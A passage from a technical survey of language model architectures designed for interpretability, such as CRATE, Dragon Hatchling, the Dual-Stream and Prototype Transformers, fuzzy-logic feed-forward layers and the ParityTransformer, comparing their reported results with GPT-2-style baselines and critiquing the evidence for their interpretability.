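Each repetition adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error $Z-DA$, subtracts a small constant, and sets negative results to zero with a ReLU. The ReLU is therefore there to remove weak coefficients.

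*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) adapts CRATE to text. It hides later tokens from the attention step and gives $D$ four times as many columns as a token vector has entries, to match GPT-2's feed-forward layers. The model starts from $A=0$ and runs the coding step twice, with $\eta$ and $\lambda$ both set to 0.1. On the first pass, the coefficient of any dictionary direction whose dot product with the token is below 0.1 stays at zero.

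The layer then passes on $DA$ instead of adding it to the incoming vector, so CRATE's final vector is not a plain sum of layer outputs. Researchers therefore can't trace direct connections between distant layers as they can in a Transformer, even though CRATE was designed to be more interpretable.

### CRATE as a language model

Bai and Ma trained CRATE in five sizes on The Pile, alongside GPT-2-style models with the same depth, width and number of heads. They used 100 billion tokens for each of the four smaller pairs and 160 billion for the largest. They scored each neuron by having one language model explain it and another predict its activity from the explanation. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activity, in percent. The table gives the scores on randomly chosen text, with CRATE first in each cell. They plot the losses of the two largest pairs but do not list the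 values.

| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Loss | Neuron score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.54 / 6.64 | 4.06 / 3.83 | 4.8 / 8.9 |
| 2 | 6.64 / 6.83 | 3.55 / 3.23 | 6.95 / 1.95 |
| 3 | 6.74 / 7.03 | 3.46 / 3.11 | 8.43 / 1.37 |
| 6 | 55.9 / 81.1 | – | 6.36 / 3.14 |
| 12 | 81.2 / 123.6 | – | 5.12 / 2.67 |

CRATE predicted text considerably worse than GPT-2. The gap in loss widened from 0.23 with one layer to 0.35 with three, and the three-layer CRATE had a higher loss than even the two-layer GPT-2. These gaps are far larger than those between bilinear layers and SwiGLU. The largest CRATE model also learned more slowly than GPT-2, though its loss was still falling when training ended.

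Part of the gap is due to size, since CRATE saves parameters by reusing matrices. In the 12-layer comparison, each model has about 39 million parameters in its token embeddings. Excluding those, CRATE has only half as many parameters as GPT-2. A CRATE model with as many parameters as GPT-2 would be a fairer test of the derived layers.

Bai and Ma's headline improvement of up to 103 percent in interpretability comes from the six-layer models, where the score rose from 3.14 to 6.36. The two- and three-layer models improved even more in relative terms, while the one-layer CRATE scored lower than GPT-2. These scores all represent correlations below 0.1, so the explanations predict very little of what the neurons do in either model. On two other measures, which include the texts that activate a neuron most, the 12-layer models were close, at 6.8 against 6.34 and 8.88 against 8.65.

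CRATE's smaller size does not explain its higher scores. The 12-layer CRATE and the six-layer GPT-2 both have about 81 million parameters, but on random text CRATE scored 5.12 and GPT-2 scored 3.14. Bai and Ma also found that a half-trained CRATE scored lower than the fully trained one, which suggests that poor prediction alone does not make neurons easier to explain.

However, the result depends on which model predicts the activity. On one of the other measures, the two-layer CRATE averaged about 7.8 and GPT-2 about 4.4 when LLaMA-2-7B made the predictions. The advantage almost disappeared with the larger LLaMA-2-70B, where the scores were 7.3 and 7.1. With six layers, CRATE kept most of its advantage, scoring 8.3 against 5.6 for GPT-2.

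CRATE's measured activations were also denser than those of GPT-2's feed-forward neurons, which is unexpected in a network designed to be sparse. Bai and Ma reply that CRATE's coefficients represent the whole token vector, whereas GPT-2 adds the output of its neurons to a dense residual stream. The density may still have raised CRATE's scores, since a neuron that is inactive on most random texts has little activity to predict. Bai and Ma give this reason for the low scores of sparse autoencoders on long texts. On short texts, autoencoders trained on GPT-2 scored higher than CRATE.

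### Whether trained layers follow the objective

The derivation predicts that, at every layer, the attention step lowers $R^c$ and the coding step makes the vectors sparser. Researchers can test this prediction, which is an advantage over ordinary Transformers. In a longer paper, *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction: Compression Is All There Is?* (2023), CRATE's designers report that trained layers do both and that untrained layers do so poorly.

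However, an independent test by Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, passed random vectors through 12 of CRATE's attention steps and found that $R^c$, which the steps are meant to lower, rose at every one. The cause is the term that the derivation drops. For a single token with value $z$ in a single direction, and with $\alpha=\gamma=1$, $R^c$ is $\tfrac12\log(1+z^2)$ and its gradient is $z/(1+z^2)$. A descent step with the exact gradient moves $z$ from 1 to $1-0.5=0.5$ and lowers $R^c$ from 0.35 to 0.11. In CRATE's version, softmax gives the only token a weight of one, so the step expands $z$ to $1+1=2$ and raises $R^c$ to 0.80.

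Hu and colleagues then trained complete CRATE networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. They tracked the objective with its sign reversed, so lower values are better. In untrained networks, this quantity fell over the first nine of 12 layers and then rose, so the layers together worked roughly as designed even though the attention step alone did not. Training raised the quantity at almost every layer. They suspect that strong compression discards information the classifier needs, and that training counteracts this compression.

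The two groups' results are partly compatible, because each layer of a trained network can lower the quantity even if training has raised its overall level. But the groups disagree about untrained networks, and it is hard to say who is right because they used different measures.

Hu and colleagues also compared versions of the attention step on CIFAR-10. The step as derived gave an accuracy of 76.9 percent, and reversing its sign, so that it does lower $R^c$, gave 81.5 percent. The version of CRATE used in practice replaces the output matrices with freely learned ones, a change the derivation does not justify, and it reached 86.7 percent. Following the objective more faithfully therefore improved accuracy, but less than departing from the derivation did. The objective is still related to performance. Among models of the same width, those with better values of the objective tended to have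 a smaller gap between training and test loss (a rank correlation of 0.445), and adding the objective to the training loss improved accuracy slightly.

These experiments all used images. Unlike the image models, the language model that Bai and Ma describe has an attention step that also shrinks the old vector, which partly restores the missing term. But their published code has a separately learned output matrix, like the less faithful version of CRATE. Nobody seems to have repeated Hu and colleagues' measurements on the language model. Bai and Ma did find that after 1.6 billion tokens of training, later layers had fewer active coefficients than earlier ones, as the derivation predicts, though this trend faded as training went on.

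### One layer with several purposes

Two years after CRATE was introduced, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), from the same group, derived its attention step from a different starting point. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* assumes that each token vector consists of a signal in its own subspace plus random noise in all the others. Attention reduces the noise because tokens from the same subspace have large dot products and reinforce each other's signal. The paper proves that, with high probability, each layer multiplies the ratio of signal to noise by the same factor, $1+\eta\tau$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ a threshold on the attention weights. With a factor of 1.5, twelve layers would multiply the ratio by about 130.

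The theorem assumes that the subspaces are perpendicular and known in advance, that there is little noise, and that a cut-off removes small attention weights. In the trained models, the subspaces are unknown and may differ from layer to layer, and ordinary softmax replaces the cut-off. The theorem is evidence that the equation can remove noise under ideal conditions, but it does not establish whether the equation does so in a trained language model.

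This derivation needs no feed-forward or coding layer, so Wang and colleagues left that layer out. They trained language models with the derived attention, models with ordinary attention but no feed-forward layers, and GPT-2, all on the same web text. They then tested all the models on other texts without further training.

| Model | Parameters | Loss on WikiText | Loss on LAMBADA | Last word correct on LAMBADA |
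|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived attention only | 102M | 4.65 | 4.70 | 25% |
| Derived attention only, larger | 182M | 4.22 | 4.47 | 29% |
| Ordinary attention only | 122M | 4.19 | 4.42 | 38% |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 4.13 | 4.32 | 40% |

Wang and colleagues describe the performance as comparable, and on the Penn Treebank, an older text collection, the larger derived model did better than GPT-2 (5.08 against 5.75, where lower is better). But on LAMBADA it was far less accurate than GPT-2, despite having almost 50 percent more parameters. Most of that gap seems to come from using one matrix for queries, keys and values, because the model with ordinary attention came close to GPT-2 without any feed-forward layers. A head that can only match similar tokens may be poorly suited to finding the missing last word of a passage.

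Other derivations make the layer's purpose even less clear. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) keeps the sparse rate reduction objective but moves one of its terms into the training loss, and derives an attention-only network from the rest. *PRISM* (2026) also starts from a coding-rate objective and derives a Transformer as an operator that separates signal from noise. If several starting points lead to much the same attention layer, we cannot tell from its equation alone which purpose the layer serves in a trained model.

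The same objective can also lead to quite different layers. *Token Statistics Transformer* (2024) rewrites the coding-rate objective and derives a layer that never compares pairs of tokens. The layer summarises the tokens by the average square of each coordinate, so its computation grows linearly with the length of the text. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the rewritten objective agrees with the original only if the summary is taken along suitable directions. *Structured Token Statistics Transformer* (2026) gets closer to the original by also tracking how coordinates within small groups vary together. In one small run, this lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 from 326 to 319, a drop in loss of about 0.02. Both figures are very high, so we can learn little from the experiment about competitive language models.

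### Dragon Hatchling's neurons and synapses

Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, start from a model of the brain instead of an objective. Their design, BDH, comes from the company Pathway and has $n$ neurons joined by connections called synapses. Training fixes some synapses permanently, while others act as short-term memory and change with each token the model reads.

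The memory follows a rule known as Hebbian learning, in which a synapse becomes stronger when the neurons at its two ends are active in succession. Two lists, $x$ and $y$, hold the activity of all $n$ neurons at different stages of the computation, and a matrix $S_l$ holds the synapse strengths of layer $l$. For each token, the layer computes

$$x_l=x_{l-1}+\max(0,\;G_x\,y_{l-1}),$$
$$y_l=\max(0,\;G_y\,S_l\,x_l)\odot x_l,$$

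and then updates the memory for the next token:

$$S_l\leftarrow\big(S_l+y_{l-1}\,x_l^{\top}\big)\,U.$$

The matrices $G_x$ and $G_y$ contain the fixed connections, and $U$ makes old memories fade or marks their position by a rotation. Suppose that at one token, neuron 7 has a strength of 1.5 in $y$ and neuron 3 then has a strength of 2 in $x$. The synapse between them grows by $1.5\times2=3$. If neuron 3 has a strength of 1 at a later token, the memory sends a signal of 3 towards neuron 7, ignoring fading and rotation.

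Kosowski and colleagues compare this to a logical inference that reaches fact 7 from fact 3 and the stored implication that 3 implies 7. They treat a synapse's strength as a bias towards considering that implication next, not as a truth value. The same rule is a form of linear attention, in which the dot product of two tokens' $x$ vectors serves as the attention weight. Since no entry of $x$ is negative, two tokens match only to the extent that they activate the same neurons.

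#### The version that runs on graphics processors

Kosowski and colleagues trained a more compact version, BDH-GPU. A model with 25 million parameters has 32,768 neurons, so each full matrix of connections would contain over a billion entries. BDH-GPU instead writes the fixed connections as products, $G_x=D_xE$ and $G_y=D_yE$. The matrix $E$ compresses the activity of all the neurons into 256 numbers, and $D_x$ and $D_y$ expand these numbers again. These three matrices contain almost all the parameters. Normalisation at two points in each layer keeps training stable. Apart from the placement of these normalisations, every BDH-GPU model is equivalent to some BDH model with individual connections.

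The compression changes what "local" means. In BDH, a neuron sends signals along its own connections, but in BDH-GPU, all neurons contribute to a shared message of 256 numbers that every neuron receives. Kosowski and colleagues liken this to a radio broadcast. BDH-GPU also stores the memory in compressed form, as $ES_l$, so the running model doesn't hold individual synapse strengths, and researchers have to calculate them.

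ReLU prevents negative activity, and after training only about 5 percent of the neurons are active for a given token, even though training included no sparsity penalty. Kosowski and colleagues give this figure for $y$ in one place and for $x$ in another. Five percent of 32,768 neurons is still about 1,600, so a complete account of even one token would be long.

#### Synapses and single concepts

Kosowski and colleagues report that, even in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, certain synapses strengthen whenever the text deals with a particular concept, and that the same synapses respond across several prompts. One could then learn part of what the model has taken from a text by checking the strength of a single synapse. An ordinary Transformer's stored keys and values have no such units with a fixed place.

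The claim covers only "some basic features". With over a billion pairs of neurons in each layer, a search will also find many synapses that track a given concept by chance. The agreement across prompts makes chance a less likely explanation. A stronger test would select the synapses using one set of texts, measure how often they respond to anything else in another set, and then change their strength to see whether the model's predictions change accordingly.

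The fixed connections also have some structure. In a trained model, the strong entries of $D_xE$ form a network with densely connected groups of neurons and a few neurons with very many connections. The network shows which neurons work together, but not what any group represents.

### How BDH compares with GPT-2

Kosowski and colleagues compared BDH-GPU with GPT-2-style Transformers on language modelling and translation, at sizes from 10 million to one billion parameters. They found that BDH-GPU generally did as well as or better than a Transformer with the same number of parameters and the same training data, and learned more from each token. In the translation experiment, the variant they singled out as matching the Transformer at every size was an extended one with extra gates. Its equations are more complicated than those of the design whose simplicity they emphasise.

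Unless the software skips inactive neurons, BDH-GPU performs several times as many multiplications as a Transformer with the same number of parameters. All its layers share the same three matrices, so a model with eight layers uses each weight eight times per token, while GPT-2 uses each of its layer weights once. A Transformer with the same amount of computation could be much larger and would probably have a lower loss. The experiments therefore show that BDH-GPU makes good use of limited parameters and data, but not that it matches a Transformer with equal computation. GPT-2 is also an old design for the comparison.

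No independent group seems to have replicated the language results. Pathway's newer results concern puzzles. In August 2026 the company announced BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter model. According to Pathway's *The Post-Transformer era starts here*, it solved 29.5 percent of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, within two attempts and at $0.0007 per task. An Amazon blog post linked from Pathway (2026) gives the score as 29.2 percent. Pathway also reports 97.4 percent on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles.

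Pathway (2026) reports that Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the original Transformer paper, and Richard Zhong reproduced the ARC-AGI-1 results. Their reproduction makes a simple error less likely, but Pathway lists Kaiser among its investors and advisers, so he isn't an independent judge. The cost comparison is also uneven. Pathway calculated its own cost from hardware time, whereas the costs of competing models may be the prices their developers charge.

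These results don't measure how well BDH predicts text or show that it is interpretable. BDH-CQ solves puzzles in its internal state without writing out intermediate steps, so the only way to follow its reasoning is to read its neurons and synapses. Pathway has so far demonstrated this only for simple concepts.

### A layer's purpose and its learned content

CRATE and BDH are both based on the idea that a network is easier to understand if there is a reason for its equations. The equations themselves are easier to understand, since we know why CRATE contains a ReLU and why a BDH synapse grows, while Shazeer could give no reason for the success of SwiGLU. Researchers can also check whether a layer does what its derivation predicts, as Hu and colleagues did.

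But the derivations hold for any values of the weights, whether random or trained on 160 billion tokens. Any difference between the random network and the trained one must therefore come from the learned values in $U_k$ and $D$, or in $E$, $D_x$ and $D_y$. CRATE's derivation assumes that head $k$ already has a suitable subspace. Training sets that subspace to improve next-token prediction, so it may not correspond to a recognisable kind of content, and the layer may not keep optimising the original objective.

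Both teams had to run their models on text to find out what the models had learned. Bai and Ma asked a language model to explain CRATE's neurons from examples of their activity, and Kosowski and colleagues looked for synapses that respond to a concept. Researchers use much the same methods on ordinary Transformers. CRATE and BDH may offer better units to examine, such as sparse coefficients or synapses with a fixed place, but experiments have to test this case by case because a derivation can't settle it. A derivation also can't reveal a backdoor, since a network with a backdoor has exactly the same equations as one without.

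## Restricting channels and hidden units to readable roles

Designers can limit what a part of the network can do, instead of deriving a layer from a stated purpose. If only attention can write to a certain vector, or if a hidden unit can only compute "A and not B", people know something about that part before training starts. Several designs from 2026 take this approach while keeping the overall structure of a Transformer.

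### Separate streams and separate heads

In an ordinary Transformer, all layers add their outputs to the same residual stream, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which layer contributed what. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, keep two running vectors at each position instead. The token stream $x_t$ starts as the token's embedding, and only attention layers add to it. The context stream $x_e$ starts at zero, and only feed-forward layers add to it:

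$$x_t\leftarrow x_t+\mathrm{Attn}(x_t+x_e,\;x_t),\qquad x_e\leftarrow x_e+\mathrm{FFN}(x_t+x_e).$$

An attention layer computes its queries and keys from the sum of both streams but takes its values from the token stream alone. A feed-forward layer can therefore influence where a head attends, but no head can copy a feed-forward layer's output. If the attention weights and normalisation factors are held fixed, the token stream is a linear function of the token embeddings plus constant terms, as in Elhage and colleagues' attention-only models.

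The other restriction concerns the heads. With a width of 512 and eight heads, each head has its own slice of 64 numbers. An ordinary dense matrix lets every number affect every other. With independent mixing, each slice has its own matrix and nothing passes between slices. With Kronecker mixing, slices can be combined only as wholes:

$$y_k=\sum_h W_{kh}\,x_h,$$

where $x_h$ is the slice of head $h$ and $W_{kh}$ is a single number. If two heads have the slices $(1,2)$ and $(4,0)$, and the weights are 1 and 0.5, the new slice is $(3,2)$. A dense matrix has 262,144 entries, the independent version has 32,768, and the Kronecker version has 64, which fit in a small table that shows how strongly each head feeds each other head.

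Neither Kronecker mixing nor independent mixing can express everything the other can, although Kerce and Fox describe Kronecker mixing as more expressive. Kronecker mixing cannot swap two numbers within a slice, and independent mixing cannot move anything between slices.

The models had six layers and were trained on school materials for mathematics, science and reading. Their size is given as 29 million parameters in the abstract but about 23 million in the description of the experiments. Queries and keys stayed dense throughout. The feed-forward hidden units used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

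| Values and attention output | Feed-forward layer | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | about 8% |

These figures leave out part of the increase in loss, because the dense baseline already has two streams. In a separate comparison with a larger vocabulary and less training, a single-stream model had a loss of 2.58 and the two-stream model 2.67. Splitting the stream therefore raised the loss by about 3.5 percent, more than Kronecker mixing did. The recommended Kronecker version probably has a loss about 6 percent higher than an ordinary Transformer's. That estimate is rough, because what appears to be the same Kronecker configuration has a loss of 2.48 in one experiment and 2.84 in another, a larger difference than any of the increases in the table.

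The best evidence that isolated heads take on distinct roles comes from a test of coreference, the task of working out who or what a word such as "she" refers to. In the model with independent heads and dense feed-forward layers, one head attended most strongly to the correct earlier word in 48.3 percent of cases. In the dense model, several heads shared the task, each attending most strongly to the correct word in 25 to 30 percent of cases. In the Kronecker tables, weights were near one in early layers and reached 3.5 in the last layers, and one head exchanged information with most of the others. These tables show which heads are connected, but not what information passes between them.

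Kerce and Fox also multiplied all attention scores by 16 in trained models, so that each head gave nearly all its weight to one token. The loss rose by 16 percent with Kronecker mixing, 20 percent with dense mixing and 27 percent with independent heads. They conclude that the models learned discrete algorithms that select single tokens. But the loss rose only slightly more in the dense model than in the Kronecker model, and most in the model with independent heads, so the restrictions don't seem to cause this behaviour.

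Removing the context stream from a trained model raised the loss from 2.85 to 3.12, while removing the token stream raised it to 3.89. Much of the prediction thus depends on the token stream, which is easier to analyse but also has the advantage of containing the current word.

### Communication through a few channels

The Dual-Stream Transformer still lets a head connect any two tokens. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with 32 channels in each layer, each belonging to a learned vector called a prototype. Tokens can exchange information only through these channels.

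A token first writes to the channels. The layer takes the dot product of the token's vector with every prototype, and softmax turns the 32 results into write weights that sum to one. Each channel then keeps a running average of what earlier tokens have written:

$$m_{ik}=\frac{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{jk}\,Vx_j}{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{jk}}.$$

Here $w_{jk}$ is the weight with which token $j$ writes to channel $k$, $V$ is a learned matrix, and $\beta_k$ is a learned number between zero and one that makes older contributions fade. The layer compares a transformed version of token $i$'s vector with the prototypes to get the read weights $r_{ik}$. It then outputs $U\sum_k r_{ik}m_{ik}$, where $U$ is another learned matrix.

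Suppose a channel has $\beta=0.5$. The previous token, "women", wrote to it with weight 0.8, and the token before that, "the", with weight 0.1. After fading, the weights are 0.4 and 0.025, so "women" makes up 94 percent of the average. Any token that reads from this channel receives mostly information about "women".

If a channel held information about both women and dates, a token reading from it would get a blend of the two. Training therefore favors keeping different subjects in different channels. But the blending also prevents the layer from picking out one earlier word from a channel that has received many. In small models, increasing the text length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens worsened the Prototype Transformer's perplexity from 80.7 to 83.0, while an ordinary Transformer's improved from 62.7 to 61.9. Doubling the width removed most of this problem.

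The main model has 12 layers and a width of 512, which implies roughly 40 million parameters. Yordanov and colleagues trained it on about 340,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Its perplexity was 29.5, against 25.8 for a LLaMA-style Transformer with the same depth and width, a difference in loss of 0.13. Two other models whose computation grows linearly with text length, Mamba and DeltaNet (a form of linear attention), reached 26.5 and 31.5 respectively.

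On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, the Prototype Transformer averaged 67.6 after fine-tuning, compared with 71.6 for the ordinary Transformer. It was nearly as good at recognising whether a film review was positive (90.0 against 90.8) but much worse at rating how similar two sentences are (66.2 against 78.3). But a language model that judged longer generated texts rated the Prototype Transformer's higher, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 57 percent of comparisons.

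#### What the channels contain

To find out what the prototypes represent, Yordanov and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the ten texts that most activated each one. GPT-5.1 named the main theme and rated how clearly it stood out from others on a scale of 1 to 10. Prototypes averaged 6.5, the ordinary Transformer's attention heads 5.0, and random sets of texts 3.2. Features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Transformer scored 5.9 or 5.5, depending on how the researchers selected them. The researchers believe that choosing the features that varied most or were active most often favours the autoencoder, but it may do the opposite, since a feature that is active on many texts is likely to be less specific.

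Some prototypes have an obvious meaning. One in the first layer responded to negative contractions such as "don't" and "can't" in all ten texts. But another received the label "educational or expository texts", which is not very informative for a model trained on educational web pages. GPT-5.1 found an average of 3.9 unrelated themes per prototype, so a typical channel carries more than one concept. The researchers warn that the labels are approximate and that some prototypes remain polysemantic.

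The fading rate is easier to read, since $\beta_k$ gives the number of tokens after which a contribution has halved. One channel with a half-life of 5 tokens responded to phrases such as "in the", and one with a half-life of 12 responded to expressions of change such as "from … to". Across all prototypes, channels with longer half-lives responded to a somewhat wider variety of words, but the link was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 between half-life and repetition.

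Editing a channel gives more direct evidence of what it does. One prototype in a late layer responded to words such as "women" and "girls". In the sentence that activated this prototype most strongly, blocking writes to its channel lowered the probability of "women" by 16.6 percent, from 3.2 to about 2.7 percent. Blocking a prototype for male words raised it by 17 percent. But in the other four sentences tested, blocking the female prototype sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the probability of "women", and the average change was close to zero.

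Blocking a prototype for New Zealand had a more consistent effect, lowering the probability of "Zealand" in all four test sentences, by 10 percent on average. The researchers also trained the model from three random starts and found a prototype for COVID each time. In one of these models, blocking the prototype lowered the probability of "COVID" by 22 percent in one sentence and raised it by 27 percent in another. Perplexity usually changed by less than 1 percent, which the researchers take as a sign that the edits are precise. But edits with such small intended effects would probably have small side effects too.

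### Hidden units that compute "and" and "and not"

The Prototype Transformer keeps the usual SwiGLU feed-forward layers, so its channels say nothing about how the model combines features within a token. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, restricts exactly this step. Two linear maps and a sigmoid produce two lists of numbers between zero and one:

$$A=\sigma(W_ax),\qquad B=\sigma(W_bx).$$

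Each number represents the degree to which some property holds. From each pair of numbers, $A$ and $B$, the layer computes $A\cdot B$ ("A and B") and $A\cdot(1-B)$ ("A and not B"). If A is "verb" with a value of 0.9 and B is "plural" with a value of 0.2, the results are 0.18 for a plural verb and 0.72 for a verb that is not plural. An output matrix turns these values into a full-width vector.

The layer resembles a bilinear layer because it multiplies two maps of the input. The sigmoid keeps every factor between zero and one, which makes "not" easy to express, but the layer is no longer a polynomial, so the eigenvector analysis of bilinear layers doesn't apply. Bounding the factors also changes what the layer learns easily. In a separate test without attention, Oskin trained small networks to compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. With one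 layer, the fuzzy units handled strings of eight bits, GELU units six and bilinear units two. With four layers, the bilinear network also reached eight, because each further layer doubles the degree of its polynomial.

#### Matching GELU with a quarter of the layer

For language, Oskin trained a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. After one pass through the data, its perplexity was 19.11, compared with 19.00 for a model of the same size with only GELU units. After a second pass, the figures were 18.36 and 18.32, a difference in loss of about 0.002. Each figure comes from a single run, but the increase in perplexity is very small.

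Only a quarter of each feed-forward layer's parameters went to fuzzy units, and the rest went to ordinary GELU units. With half the parameters in fuzzy units, perplexity after one pass rose to 21.6. With three quarters, training ran normally for about 136,000 steps and then collapsed. With fuzzy units alone, it collapsed after about 16,000. Oskin suspects that the gradients become badly behaved when many sigmoids are close to zero or one. Limiting the size of the layer's output only delayed the collapse. So nobody has yet trained a language model in which every hidden unit has a logical form.

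The fuzzy model was also worse at grammar. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one, it scored 79.0 percent after two passes and the GELU model 82.3. Some of the largest losses involved words such as "ever", which usually need a negation or a question earlier in the sentence. This is surprising because the layer was designed to express negation. Oskin attributes the losses to how the layer uses its parameters. The two outputs of a pair always add up to A, so a pair provides one independent feature and one product, while two GELU units with the same number of parameters provide two independent features.

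#### How much logic survives training

Every fuzzy unit has a logical form, but most don't work as logical operations in practice. After the first layer, B was usually close to one half whatever the token, which reduces both "A and B" and "A and not B" to half of A. The unit then works as an ordinary gate with one input. Among the model's 4,608 pairs, Oskin found fewer than ten units that clearly combined two properties, almost all in the first layer. In one of them, A was active on very common tokens, and B separated function words such as "the" from names such as "Antonio" and "Nintendo".

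Switching off this unit hardly changed the predictions, because other units carried the same information. When Oskin removed the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output, the damage was 148 times as large as from removing a random direction. The unit's activity therefore indicates a property the model uses, but attributing a prediction to this unit alone would be wrong.

Training on text gradually weakened the logic. In the first layer, the average value of "A and B" fell from 0.195 early in training to 0.087 after two passes. In networks trained on parity, by contrast, the share of units that used both inputs jumped from under 1 percent to 48 percent just when the network solved the task. Whether a network uses the logic its designer makes available depends on what it has to predict.

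#### Units that remember for a moment

The fuzzy units combine only properties of the current token, which may be another reason for their trouble with grammar. Oskin therefore added units that keep a short memory:

$$E_t=\max(M_t,\;\gamma E_{t-1}),$$

where $M_t$ is the degree to which a property holds at token $t$, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the memory fades. A second type of unit keeps a fading average instead of a maximum. All units started with $\gamma$ near 0.99, which preserves a memory for dozens of tokens, but training shortened the typical half-life to 1.5 tokens.

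Four of these units responded to a word that is often followed by a particular later word. One responded to "neither" with a strength of 0.57 and raised the score of "nor". With a typical fading rate, its value is still about 0.36 at "quick" in "neither quick nor", so it can help to predict "nor". The others connected "rather" with "than", "made" with "by", and "turning" with "into". These are among the clearest descriptions of individual units in any of the designs, and finding them did not require a sparse autoencoder. However, they are based on when each unit is active and which words its output weights make more likely, and were not tested by switching the units off.

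Adding the memory units and a learned scaling factor for each layer raised the BLiMP score after two passes to 81.0 percent, closing about half the gap to the GELU model. By a rough measure, people could name the function of only about 2 percent of the model's parameters, and Oskin does not describe the whole network as understandable.

### A fixed code in place of a learned dictionary

Oskin's fuzzy units have a known operation, but their inputs are still directions in a crowded residual stream. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) restricts the inputs instead. In its ParityTransformer, each feed-forward layer receives a sum of a few directions chosen from a fixed list of tens of thousands. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but the model must use the sum to make its predictions, which greatly reduces the autoencoder's usual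 problem of describing features that the model doesn't use.

A 24-layer model of width 2,048 would grow from 1.3 to 4.5 billion parameters if each layer had a learned dictionary of 32,768 directions, along with the matrices that select among them. The ParityTransformer avoids this growth by calculating each direction from its index in the dictionary.

#### How the code works

The code writes a feature's number in binary. Each coordinate of the feature's direction depends on a fixed subset of the bits. The coordinate is positive if the subset contains an even number of ones and negative if it contains an odd number. A width of four and three bits are enough for a small example:

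- The first coordinate checks the first bit.
- The second coordinate checks the second bit.
- The third coordinate checks the first two bits together.
- The fourth coordinate checks the third bit.

Feature 5 is 101 in binary. The first, third and fourth coordinates each check bits that contain a single one, so they are negative. The second checks bits that contain no ones, so it is positive. Scaled to length one, the direction is $\tfrac12(-1,1,-1,-1)$. Feature 3 is 011, which gives $\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,-1)$, and feature 6 is 110, which gives $\tfrac12(-1,-1,1,1)$. The dot product of features 5 and 3 is zero, and that of features 5 and 6 is −0.5. The three bits give eight directions in four-dimensional space, and no two of them have a dot product with an absolute value above 0.5.

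Larger widths allow the directions to be much closer to perpendicular. Mack and colleagues choose the subsets with a method from the theory of error-correcting codes, which Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to them. For a width of $d$, it provides up to $d^2$ directions and guarantees that no two have a dot product larger than

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt d}+\frac1d$$

in size. For a width of 2,048, this allows about four million directions with dot products below 0.045. The features are still in superposition, but with a known limit on how much any two overlap. The rule for generating them takes up only 2,048 rows of 22 bits.

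#### How the model chooses features

Comparing the input with every direction would still take too long, so the model searches from the top down. The highest level consists of the input vector's coordinates, and the model keeps the 16 largest in absolute value. Each of these has a fixed set of "children" among the coded directions, whose numbers are found by flipping fixed patterns of bits in the parent's number. The model compares the input only with these children and keeps the best 32. It then multiplies each of the 48 chosen directions by its score, adds them together, and rescales the sum to the length of the original input before passing it to the feed-forward layer.

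The search limits which features can occur together, because a coded feature can be active only if one of its parents is. In early experiments, up to 90 percent of features were never chosen by the end of training. Standardising each feature's scores by their usual mean and spread solved this.

#### Cost and evidence

Mack and colleagues trained ParityTransformer models with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters, roughly the range of the GPT-2 family, on 20 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. The larger model with two levels of features reached a loss of 2.808, while a dense Transformer of the same size reached 2.828 after 3 billion tokens. At the smaller size, the corresponding losses were 3.158 for the ParityTransformer after 20 billion tokens and 3.135 for the dense Transformer after 2.1 billion. The ParityTransformer needed about seven to nine times as much data to reach a similar loss.

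The ParityTransformer also took longer per token, by a factor of 1.2 at the larger size and 1.5 at the smaller one. Together, these differences mean it needs about 8 times as much training compute at 1.3 billion parameters and 14 times as much at 203 million, though the researchers give a range of 8 to 14 for the larger size. They consider this increase manageable, and it is far below the 100 to 1,000 times that Leo Gao and co-workers estimated in 2025 for models with almost all weights at zero. But the larger dense model was still early in training, having seen only about two tokens per parameter. The comparison doesn't show how much compute a ParityTransformer would need to match a dense model trained for much longer.

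The researchers compared the ParityTransformer's features with those of sparse autoencoders trained on the dense models. Single features predicted properties of a text slightly better, scoring 0.802 against 0.786 for the best autoencoder. There was also almost no feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. The ParityTransformer's features are thus more closely tied to its computation, but they are harder to describe in words. Explanations written by a language model scored 0.796 for how well they fitted these features, against 0.859 and 0.891 for two kinds of autoencoder.

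In another test, the researchers tried to switch a prediction by changing one, two or four features, for instance from "he" to "she" after a sentence about an occupation. This succeeded more often in the ParityTransformer than with autoencoders, perhaps partly because one edit in the ParityTransformer could replace one feature with another, while an edit to an autoencoder changed only one feature. Steering generated text towards a topic also worked somewhat better in the ParityTransformer, but its best average score was only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 2, against 0.18 for the autoencoder.

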